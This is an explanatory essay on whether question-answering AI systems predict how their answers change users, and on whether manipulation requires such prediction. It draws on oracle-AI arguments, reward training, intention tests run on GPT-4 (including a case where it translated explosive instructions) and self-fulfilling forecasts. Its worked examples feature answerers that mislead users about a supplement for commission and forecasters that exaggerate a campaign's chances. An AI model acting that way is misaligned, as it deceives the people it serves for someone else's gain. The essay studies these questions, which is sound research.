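# Do question-answering AI systems model how their answers affect users?

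## What would it mean for an AI to model the effects of its own answers?

An AI system that answers questions affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers. For example, someone might ask whether a food supplement works and decide whether to buy it after reading the reply. The system can influence that decision without predicting it, just as a road sign slows drivers down without any model of drivers. Researchers in AI safety care about this difference because of an argument about manipulation. According to the argument, a system that cannot predict how an answer will change its reader cannot set out to use the answer to change the reader. The argument applies to any answerer (an AI system whose output is an answer to a question) and its user (the person who asks the question and reads the answer).

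Early discussions concerned a hypothetical machine called an oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined in *Thinking inside the box* as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They assumed a system at least as intelligent as a human, running on an isolated computer that its keepers could reset, with read-only access to background information. Such a machine seems easier to control than one that acts freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, wrote that people keep reinventing the idea, usually remarking that such a system would need no goals. He asked in reply whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers. Perfect isolation would not be enough to ensure safety because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the answers themselves affect the world, and a skilled oracle might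 persuade its keepers to give it more control. Advice can also change the outcome it is about, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists among the open problems of oracles.

Most present-day question-answering systems are language models, which are first trained to predict text. At each position in a text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are chunks of text that may be words or parts of words, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The training text runs to trillions of tokens, much of it from web pages. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). This objective does not specifically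 reward answering a question and then stopping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage of training, continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

Reward training turns this kind of text predictor into an assistant by making high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert describes its best-known form in three steps. First, developers train the model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the standard version, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B: 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A)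 − r(B))). Third, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the new training target as a ranking of candidate behaviours rather than the observed token. Developers also use automatic checks instead of raters where they can verify an answer.

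### The claim

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) connected these two lines of work. The systems it discusses act only by producing text, much as an oracle does, but need not match human intelligence, so old worries about oracles now raise questions about systems already in use. The claim being tested is that, to manipulate a user, either kind of system must first represent how its answer will change what the user believes and does.

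Steven Byrnes made a similar claim in 2019, in a post he labelled preliminary brainstorming. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". Byrnes thought that manipulation and deception could be ruled out entirely for a system that does not know it is a program running on a physical machine. In the comments, he wrote that the system would have to represent both its own outputs and their effects to learn the link between its decisions and other people's. For example, it would have to represent that it wrote a 0 into some register, and that a programmer read the register and behaved differently as a result.

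One reader accepted the inference but doubted that anybody knew how to build such a system. Another disputed the inference, arguing that natural selection has no knowledge yet behaves much as if it were preserving itself and acquiring resources. Byrnes answered by distinguishing three levels. A system might perform a self-preserving act by chance, repeat the act after it has worked, as a population of bacteria does under selection, or perform it from the start out of foresight. He placed the self-unaware oracle at the level of chance. This is a fair reply, but it narrows the claim to deliberate influence, since a process that repeats what worked can produce the same behaviour without foresight. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether that would count as manipulation.

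Even the narrower claim would be useful if it held. An answerer without the ability could not deliberately manipulate anyone, however fluent or knowledgeable it was. Developers could test successive models, or one model at successive stages of training, to find when the ability appears. Finding it would prove much less than failing to find it, because a system could predict the effects of its answers without manipulating anyone, as good teachers do when they predict how a pupil will respond to an explanation.

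### Four abilities

"Representing how an answer will change the user" runs together several things that can come apart. A commenter made a start on separating them in 2012, in the thread under *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape from the box?*, with a series of questions. Does the AI have general intelligence? Can it model the world? Does the model include human reactions, the AI's own possible outputs, and human reactions to those outputs? After five positive answers, the commenter thought, the AI would obviously manipulate people if doing so gave better expected results. That last condition is a further ability in its own right. Leaving general intelligence aside, four abilities matter for the claim:

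1. representing what the user believes and wants (a user model);
2. predicting how a person would react to some statement;
3. predicting how the user would react to the answerer's own candidate answer (effect prediction);
4. choosing an answer because of that prediction.

Suppose a user has slept badly for months, and a friend is convinced that a herbal supplement helps. The user asks an answerer whether it works. Controlled trials have found little benefit, but the company that runs the answerer (the operator) earns a commission if the user buys the supplement. The answerer could give either of two answers, both containing only true sentences. The plain answer opens with the trials, while the selling answer opens with satisfied customers and leaves the trials to the last line.

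The question reveals a lot about the person asking it. A system with a user model might represent that this person is tired, trusts the friend, has half decided to buy and has probably never read a clinical trial. Such a model has harmless uses, such as showing which terms need explaining, and it doesn't have to include any predictions. A pharmacy's customer database can hold the same facts without predicting how the person would react to a given sentence.

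Predicting a user's reaction is a further ability. As a separate exercise, somebody might ask the answerer how a tired person would respond to reading that nine in ten customers slept better. This ability belongs to theory of mind, the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and reasoning from them. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is not looking, and the participant says where she will search. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a participant could pass without attributing any belief to Sally, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. They call this kind of mapping from cues to behaviour associative theory of mind, and reserve "causal" for an understanding of mental states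 as the causes of behaviour. Similarly, an answerer might have learned from advertising copy that "nine in ten" sells, and could then predict the tired person's reaction with hardly any model of the user, so the abilities don't strictly build on one another.

Sally's test puts the participant outside the scene, and Moore and colleagues call such tasks spectatorial. A question-answering system could do very well on these tasks and never apply the skill to the answer it is about to send. In an extreme case described by Rubi and Johannes in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), an oracle has an accurate model of the world, including the system it runs on, but makes no connection between that system and itself. Byrnes similarly imagined an AI on a supercomputer in Mexico that learns from news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer but never concludes that the project is "me". A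 shopping assistant built this way could forecast how customers respond to the shop's assistant, yet not use that forecast when it answers the question about the supplement.

It is less clear that predicting effects requires a concept of "me". An answerer that applied its general prediction skill to each of its drafts, as though a stranger had written them, would still predict their effects correctly. The prediction must be about this candidate answer and this user, and the answerer must make it before giving the answer. In the example, the answerer might predict that the user will buy with probability 0.6 after the selling answer and 0.2 after the plain one.

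The AI could make that forecast and still send the plain answer, just as a doctor usually gives a diagnosis knowing it will distress the patient. Another participant in the 2012 thread argued that an oracle that does no planning would predict the effects of its own outputs along with everything else. It would have no utility function to rank futures from better to worse, and would report the most likely one. The first commenter objected that an oracle already favours some futures over others if it revises its forecast until publishing it would not make it false. This is a real problem for forecasts of things that readers can influence, but it matters little for the supplement, because nothing the user does next can change the results of finished trials.

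To choose an answer by its predicted effect, an answerer also needs to prefer some outcomes over others and compare the candidates. For each candidate answer a, it multiplies the probability of each possible outcome o by that outcome's value and adds the results, Σ P(o | a) × V(o), then sends the candidate with the highest total. If V counts commissions, it sends the selling answer, because 0.6 is higher than 0.2. An answerer equally good at prediction would send the plain answer if V measured how well the user's beliefs match the trials. Moore and colleagues use the term "planning theory of mind" for planning how to change someone's mind based on a causal understanding of it. The purpose can be harmless. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that draws a user's attention to current flight data to get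 them to believe, correctly, that a friend's plane will probably be late.

A language model can count as choosing this way without explicitly working out such a sum. It chooses an answer because of a forecast if a different forecast would have led it to a different answer. Rubi and Johannes make the same distinction, calling an oracle consequence-aware if it considers the effects of a prediction when choosing which prediction to make, and consequence-blind otherwise. Several proposals aim to build consequence-blind systems.

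### Telling them apart

A model could give the same answer promoting a supplement for several reasons. It may have imitated supplement advertising in its training text. Reward training may have favoured such answers because earlier users bought the supplement, without the model forecasting any user's reaction. Or the model may have forecast this user's reaction and chosen the answer to produce it.

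Behaviour, meaning what an answerer outputs in a given situation, is the easiest evidence to collect. An answerer that correctly predicts the reactions of many people, in cases absent from its training text, can predict reactions. Success at changing minds is harder to interpret because, as Moore and colleagues note, a model may persuade with memorised arguments, stock rhetorical techniques or facts that are new to the listener, none of which requires attention to what the listener thinks. An answerer's explanation of why it gave an answer is also just behaviour, and Kenton and colleagues warn that nobody would know whether to trust a system's account of what it is trying to do.

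Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes from each input on the way to an output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from that activity. To look for a user model, researchers could record the activity during a few thousand conversations about supplements, label each conversation by whether the user already believed in the product, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. Good accuracy means that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the probe may have picked up something that correlates with belief, such as an enthusiastic tone. Effect prediction requires a stricter test, in which the probe has to distinguish two draft answers to the same user by the reaction each would get. A probe that reads only facts about the user is evidence of a user model,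 but not of effect prediction.

Interventions give the best evidence about what causes an answer, because they change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Some change a factor outside the model. Moore and colleagues, for instance, vary whether a persuader can see what the other party knows and values or has to ask. Others change the model's internal activity. In steering, researchers change that activity along a chosen direction, perhaps one that a probe associates with "this user will buy", and check whether the output changes. If it does, that activity can influence the answer. But one direction may carry several pieces of information, and a large change can put the model into a state it would never enter on its own.

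In a good experiment on the supplement example, researchers would vary whether they tell the answerer that the user trusts only doctors or only other customers, and whether the operator earns a commission. If the answerer quotes whichever source the user trusts regardless of commission, it may just be accommodating the user. If it does so only when there is a commission, it is natural to suspect that it chooses its answer by predicted effect, though a learned habit of writing like a salesperson whenever a commission comes up would look much the same. To rule out that habit, researchers would have to find the forecast of the answer's effect inside the model, alter only that, and see whether the answer changed.

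## Does manipulation require predicting the user's reaction?

Whether manipulation requires predicting the user's reaction depends on how manipulation is defined. Some accounts require the manipulator to intend an effect on the other person, which is hard to do without expecting one. Other accounts define manipulation by how an influence works or why it came about, and on these a system could manipulate people without predicting anything about them. So if researchers searched a system that keeps promoting a supplement and found no forecast of what users will do, they would not yet have shown that it doesn't manipulate anyone.

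### Manipulation as intended influence

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Lying is one way to do this, but Noggle also discusses Iago, who uses insinuation and facts that prove nothing to convince Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, without telling an outright lie. The selling answer about the supplement moves the same lever by drawing a tired reader's attention towards the satisfied customers and away from the trials.

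Trying to do something involves an intention, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as defining manipulation by what the influencer intends.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum put more weight on concealment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites their view that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not, and could not easily become, aware of. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller version, in which the manipulator also acts intentionally and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. Deliberately exploiting a weakness requires some expectation of how the person will respond. So on both Noggle's account and this one, a manipulative answerer must in some way predict how its answer will affect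 the user.

A manipulator may be only dimly aware of expecting a reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something, plus recklessness about the means, and may be unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. These arguments reduce how much self-awareness manipulation requires, but they don't obviously remove the need for an expectation, since Joan may expect her relatives to feel guilty without admitting it.

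### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers could apply to a machine. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if the payout were guaranteed, but he would still have one if only the car's destruction were guaranteed. He therefore intended to get the payout but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

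In the formal version, slightly simplified, the agent intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do, and π′ is another policy it could have followed. U is utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The left side is the agent's average utility under π. The right side is its average utility under π′ if Y were guaranteed. When the right side is at least as large, getting Y explains why the agent preferred π. A further condition keeps Y, and the set of circumstances in which it is fixed, as small as possible, which excludes side effects like the damage to the car.

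The supplement gives a worked example. Suppose 10% of all users who ask about the product would buy it after the plain answer, and 40% would buy it after the selling answer, including everyone in the 10%. The operator earns 10 dollars per sale, and each selling answer costs it an average of 50 cents in complaints. An answerer that maximises the operator's net income gets 0.40 × 10 − 0.50 = 3.50 dollars per user from the selling answer and 0.10 × 10 = 1.00 from the plain one. If 40% would still buy after the plain answer, it would get 4.00 from that answer. Since this is more than 3.50, it would switch to the plain answer, which means it intends the sales.

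However, it does not intend all of the purchases. The 10% would have bought anyway, so fixing their purchases makes no difference and the smallness condition excludes them. Ward and colleagues make the same point about a recommender system whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system is rewarded for the watch time, but it does not intend that outcome because nothing it showed could have changed it.

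This definition requires the agent to predict the effects of its actions. Ward and colleagues calculate both sides of the inequality from the agent's own model of the world, and they prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the model. They illustrate the role of beliefs with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, although he meant to kill his uncle, because he had no idea that what he was doing would cause it.

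The same reasoning applies to deception, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. Definitions vary, but they report broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. To deceive the user in this sense, an answerer would have to internally represent the supplement as ineffective and give the selling answer to make the user believe it works. It would have no use for that answer if the user were certain to hold the false belief anyway.

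Nobody can directly observe how an answerer models the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, based on whether the agent acts differently once someone has guaranteed the outcome. They tried it on GPT-4, a 2023 model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, its original answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In another trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept going when the user mentioned an apple instead.

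Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, but on either explanation it also changed how GPT-4 understood or weighed the request. The GPT-4 trials are demonstrations on a handful of prompts, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of what the model intended.

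### Deception without a model of the receiver

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and eat the males that arrive. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, regard this as clear deception by an insect that surely has no beliefs or intentions. Biologists who study such cases need a way to distinguish deception from error without relying on intention. For example, a capuchin monkey that mistakes a harmless noise for a predator and gives the alarm misinforms its group without deceiving it.

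The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures how much information a signal m carries about a state of the world q as log₂(P(q | m) / P(q)), where P(q) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(q | m) is its probability afterwards. A signal misinforms if it makes a false state more probable or the true state less probable. The same formula can measure a change in a reader's confidence. If the user gave the supplement a 50% chance of working before the selling answer and an 80% chance after it, the answer moved the user log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, towards a claim that the trials contradict. We can calculate this without knowing anything about the sender's internal processes.

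To separate deception from error, Skyrms adds that the sender must systematically gain and the receiver lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject this condition, partly because white lies can help the listener and sometimes leave the teller worse off. They instead define deception by function, the effect that explains why a trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts. On their account, a trait or behaviour is deceptive if its function is to misinform the receiver or keep the receiver from learning something, and it succeeds. The firefly's flash is therefore deceptive, because it spread by misleading males, but the monkey's false alarm is not, because alarm calls exist thanks to the times they were accurate. *Deception as Mimicry* refines the theory in reply to several objections.

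A function can also come from a designer's intention, as a screwdriver's does, so the account covers human liars as well as insects. It also extends to reward training, which favours high-scoring outputs much as natural selection favours traits that help an animal reproduce. Suppose answers that promoted a product scored well in training because they gave users a false impression that led them to buy. That effect would explain why the trained system gives such answers, and misleading people would be their function. Suppose instead that the system learned its sales language by predicting advertisements, and the language's effect on readers played no part. Its answers would then be closer to the monkey's mistake, even if the original advertisers meant to mislead.

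The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, in which an algorithm tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or votes. The algorithm could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, that of influencing people without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them. An algorithm that selects purely for sales fits that definition without predicting anything. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* likewise argues for recognising influence that is neither intended nor accidental.

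Lawyers can also look for intent outside the AI system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. As in negligence law, foreseeable effects are those that somebody ought to have predicted. Prediction still matters under this approach, but the company, rather than the AI system, has the duty to predict.

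### Four dimensions of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues separate four questions that a single definition of manipulation tends to merge. Does the system have an incentive to influence people, meaning that doing so raises its reward during training? Does it have intent, meaning that observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective? How covert is the influence? Does it do harm?

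An incentive to influence people and manipulative behaviour can occur separately. A system that orders maths exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change what they believe, and is useful because it does so. Another system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, for lack of data or training. One with random parameters could, by a very unlikely chance, behave manipulatively without any training. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, since someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. This is contested, because many people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though their targets can see them.

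Definitions that leave out intent risk covering too much. A system exploring different behaviours in training may once do something covert and harmful that happens to earn reward. Calling that manipulation seems wrong to Carroll and colleagues, because the system does not do it consistently. *Alignment of Language Agents* also leaves intent out of its definition, which might therefore cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, so a definition that requires it is hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues contrast chance behaviour with a "deliberate, systematic pattern". A habit learned in reward training falls between the two because it is systematic but not deliberate.

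Classifying answers by the tactics they contain would avoid the question of intent but reveal little about how the answers affect people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot that, in some conditions, had instructions to pursue a hidden aim. They then scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

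### Equal sales for different reasons

Two answerers could both give the selling answer, so that 40% of users buy from each. The predicting answerer forecasts the 10% and 40% purchase rates and picks the answer that brings in more net income. The habitual answerer makes no forecast and gives the selling answer because training has linked it to questions about this supplement. Nobody could tell the two apart from their sales records, and both mislead users equally.

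Now suppose that every user is going to buy whatever the answerer says, and that both systems receive this information. The operator's net income per user, in dollars, changes as follows:

| | Plain answer | Selling answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual case | 0.10 × 10 = 1.00 | 0.40 × 10 − 0.50 = 3.50 |
| Every user will buy | 10.00 | 10.00 − 0.50 = 9.50 |

The predicting answerer switches to the plain answer, because misleading people now only loses money. The habitual answerer keeps misleading people and loses the operator 50 cents each time. This small cost matters because without it both answers would earn 10 dollars, and the predicting answerer could keep misleading people too. For this reason, Ward and colleagues' proof that their behavioural test agrees with their original definition covers only agents that always choose the best option and that drop a policy when it no longer does strictly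 better than the alternative.

The video game CoinRun provides a real example of the habit. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put a coin right in front of the agent. It ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. Nobody could have told from the coins the first agent collected in training that it was not pursuing them.

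*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adaptation to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the resulting policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

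The habitual answerer fits this description closely. If its developers retrained it on users who were all going to buy, the plain answer would score 50 cents better and the habit would tend to disappear. The training process responds to the effects of answers, and it need not predict anything either if it only tries out answers and counts sales. If a learned reward model supplies the scores, that model does predict how raters will judge an answer. This is close to predicting the answer's effect, but it happens during training, and the trained answerer need not make the same prediction.

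Language models are harder to classify, because they can adapt to new information in a prompt without retraining, as GPT-4 did when it learned of the ambulance. Passing the test doesn't prove that an answerer forecasts its effects. It might have met many users in training who had already ordered the supplement, and learned to give them the plain answer. Its switch to that answer would then come from a more elaborate habit. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because an answerer that forecasts effects might not believe or use the statement that every user will buy. The most informative trials would guarantee the sale in several ways that training is unlikely to have covered.

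### A strong claim and a weaker one

The claim that manipulation requires predicting an effect has two versions. The strong version is that all manipulative influence requires such a prediction. The best argument for it is that this prediction distinguishes manipulation from accident. If manipulation didn't require an expected effect, a clumsy answer that happened to scare someone into buying would be as manipulative as one written to scare them.

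The habitual answerer is the best objection to the strong claim. It misleads the same people as the predicting answerer, and it has the habit only because misleading people was rewarded in training. A defender of the claim can reply that only intended influence counts as manipulation. That makes the claim true by definition but much less reassuring to developers, because an answerer could pass every check for effect prediction and still persuade an extra 30 users in every 100 to buy something that hardly works. Such a habit might arise from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues note that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because human raters have rewarded the tone.

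According to the weaker claim, manipulation requires predicting the user's reaction only when it is new, tailored to a particular person or spread over several steps. The argument is that training can reinforce a tactic only after that tactic, or something like it, has worked. A system answering an unusual user about an unfamiliar product has no past success to repeat, so it must predict the effects of different answers.

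Moore and colleagues designed a persuasion task around this idea. A persuader has to get a target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C, and would choose B if it knew all the facts. The persuader can succeed only by disclosing certain facts and withholding others, and the right selection depends on what the target values and already knows. In the hardest version, the persuader has to ask questions to find this out, and the target is a bot that responds only to relevant information, so a generic argument won't work. Ward and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. It implies that a system must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes close to the best choice under a wide range of changes to that environment.

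Habits may be more complicated than the weaker claim allows. The western hog-nosed snake, which is harmless, acts like a venomous snake when a predator threatens it. If that fails, it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. The second step depends on how the predator reacts, but evolution could have produced this deception without giving the snake any ability to predict that reaction. Tailoring answers to users may likewise require only rules that link cues to tactics, such as quoting a doctor to anyone who mentions one. People are also easier to persuade than Moore and colleagues' bot, and OpenAI's o3 persuaded them without showing evidence of planning theory of mind. Richens and Everitt's result does not settle the matter, because it concerns near-optimal choices, and a question-answering system that sells to 40% of users may be far from optimal.

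The objection defeats two parts of the weaker claim, since a system can manipulate a user over several steps, or use personal details to do it, without predicting how the user will react. The third part still holds, because reliable success in situations unlike anything in training is hard to explain without such predictions. But this kind of success is difficult to test for in language models. Their training text contains so much advertising, argument and advice that a user who seems unusual to researchers may resemble thousands of people described in it.

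## When does training push an answerer to take its effects into account?

Training favours whatever lowers a model's error or raises its score, so it can push an answerer towards influencing people only if their reactions to an output can change that output's score. People's reactions can't change the score in the first stage of a language model's training.

### Predicting text that already exists

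At this stage the model predicts text that people have already written. Suppose a passage reads "The EU passed a law on corn", and the model gives most of its probability to "potatoes" as the last word. Training then makes "corn" more likely in that context. Whatever the model predicted, it receives the real word before predicting the next one. Its predictions cannot alter the text, so they cannot make later text easier to predict. Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, calls this "postdiction", because the answer already exists when the model guesses it, and argues that it creates no training incentive to manipulate the world. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, likewise note that a model trained on historical data may learn a lot about the world without learning to steer events through its predictions, since steering would not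 help it on that data.

In 2019, Byrnes had been less confident. He asked what might happen if a text predictor's outputs began to affect its later inputs. In his main example, developers ask a future system to fill in the name of a promising solar cell material, then train it further on journal articles about whatever material it names. Suppose the candidates are pyrite and hematite, and articles on pyrite tend to be confusing while those on hematite are clear. A system that looks for the most coherent continuation might answer "hematite" because it expects the articles that follow to be easier to read. It would have chosen its answer partly for the consequences, although nobody trained it to do so.

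One reader replied that a consistent predictor would not do this. Suppose the system gives the answer "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4. Each possible article on pyrite has a probability of 0.001 given the answer "pyrite", and each possible article on hematite has a probability of 0.01 given the answer "hematite". The most probable combination of answer and article involves hematite, because 0.4 × 0.01 is more than 0.6 × 0.001. But some article on pyrite is certain to follow the answer "pyrite", so the probabilities of all those articles add up to 1, and "pyrite" keeps its probability of 0.6 however confusing the articles are. The problem arises if the system searches for the most probable whole sequence, but not if it samples one word at a time from consistent probabilities.

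The same reader argued that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters, would not reward steering anyway. Byrnes had also imagined a system that completes a sentence about EU law with a plea for help from inside a computer chip, expecting somebody to respond by feeding it a long string of zeros, which would be easy to predict. But the plea would be a terrible prediction of what the EU had done, so gradient descent would immediately make it less likely, and the update would not reward it for making later predictions more accurate.

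Byrnes accepted that training would not reward steering itself, but he worried that steering could arise as a side effect of abilities that training does reward. To predict the next word well, a system has to work out what kind of passage it is reading, which also helps it predict many later words. A sufficiently capable system might also infer from general knowledge that it is an AI whose outputs affect its inputs. Suppose it thinks output X is likely and event Y unlikely, then learns that X would cause Y. It should raise its estimate of Y's probability. If it lowers its estimate of X's probability instead, it has updated in the wrong causal direction and is avoiding an output because of what that output would cause. People make the same mistake when they reject a forecast only because its consequences sound bizarre. Byrnes expected such a system to get the direction right more often than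 chance, but saw no way to guarantee it.

This kind of steering requires the system to predict effects, because it can't make the mistake until it expects X to cause Y. That fits the claim that manipulation requires such predictions. But the argument gives little reason to expect the mistake to be common or to steer answers in any consistent direction, and Byrnes left it to readers to find out whether it happens in current language models. By 2021 he had come to see it as one reasoning error among many, and thought a system would probably stop making it as it learned to monitor its own thinking.

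In Byrnes's two examples, the system makes later predictions easier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that affects even a predictor that optimises only its current prediction. In its example, a model is trained on past share prices and news, and its users trade on its forecasts. If it predicts that the market will fall, the users sell, and the market falls. The forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate once its own influence is included. A model that maximised its accuracy would look for fixed points that are hard to disturb, or for forecasts close to them that make the outcome easier to predict.

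Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous because a predictable world need not be a good one, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Users might refuse to act on a forecast that looked disastrous, but then the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good. In the stock market, users are unlikely to refuse, because anyone who hears that prices are about to fall is better off selling. Hubinger and colleagues assume only that models could plausibly maximise accuracy in this way, not that they generally will. Whether a model does so depends a lot on how the training works, as a small example shows.

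### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose an answerer announces the probability p that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so the announcement affects the result. The true probability of success, q, is

q = 0.3 + 0.5p

The answerer's error is (1 − p)² if the campaign succeeds and p² if it fails. On average, this comes to

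q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The same error is the sum of two parts, (p − q)² and q(1 − q). The first is the penalty for announcing a probability other than the true one. The second measures how unpredictable the result is, even to somebody who knows the true probability.

| Announced p | True probability q | Penalty for inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
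| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only fixed point is 0.6, where the announced and true probabilities agree. But the lowest error comes from announcing that success is certain, even though its true probability is then only 0.8. Compared with the accurate forecast, this adds 0.04 to the error through inaccuracy but removes 0.08 by making the result more predictable.

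Three forecasters could respond differently to this problem. The refitted forecaster announces a probability for a batch of campaigns, observes what share of them succeed, and announces that share next time. If it starts at 0.2, its next announcements are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. If it starts at 1, it moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, also approaching 0.6. Refitting never reveals that a less accurate announcement would have had a lower error.

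The informed forecaster knows how backers respond. It calculates the expected error for every possible announcement and announces 1.

The trial-and-error forecaster has no information about backers. It tries different announcements and repeats the ones that tend to produce low errors, so it also ends up announcing 1. It learns slowly because luck has a large effect on the error for any one campaign. The average error is 0.24 when it announces 0.6 and 0.20 when it announces 1, and it would need to make each announcement for more than 400 campaigns to distinguish that difference clearly from chance.

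The informed and trial-and-error forecasters exaggerate the campaign's chances to the same degree and influence backers equally, but only the informed one has to predict how backers will react. So the trial-and-error forecaster, like the habitual answerer, counts against the strong claim, unless influence must be intended to be manipulation. The refitted forecaster also influences backers, since a campaign does better after a forecast of 0.6 than after a forecast of 0, but its training does not favour announcements because of their influence.

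Predicting effects still gives the informed forecaster an advantage when circumstances change. Suppose backers become more cautious and the true probability falls to 0.2 + 0.5p. The expected error is now 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best announcement is 0. The informed forecaster switches to 0 as soon as it is told about the change. The trial-and-error forecaster keeps announcing 1, at an average error of 0.30, until it has tried enough alternatives to learn that 1 is no longer best.

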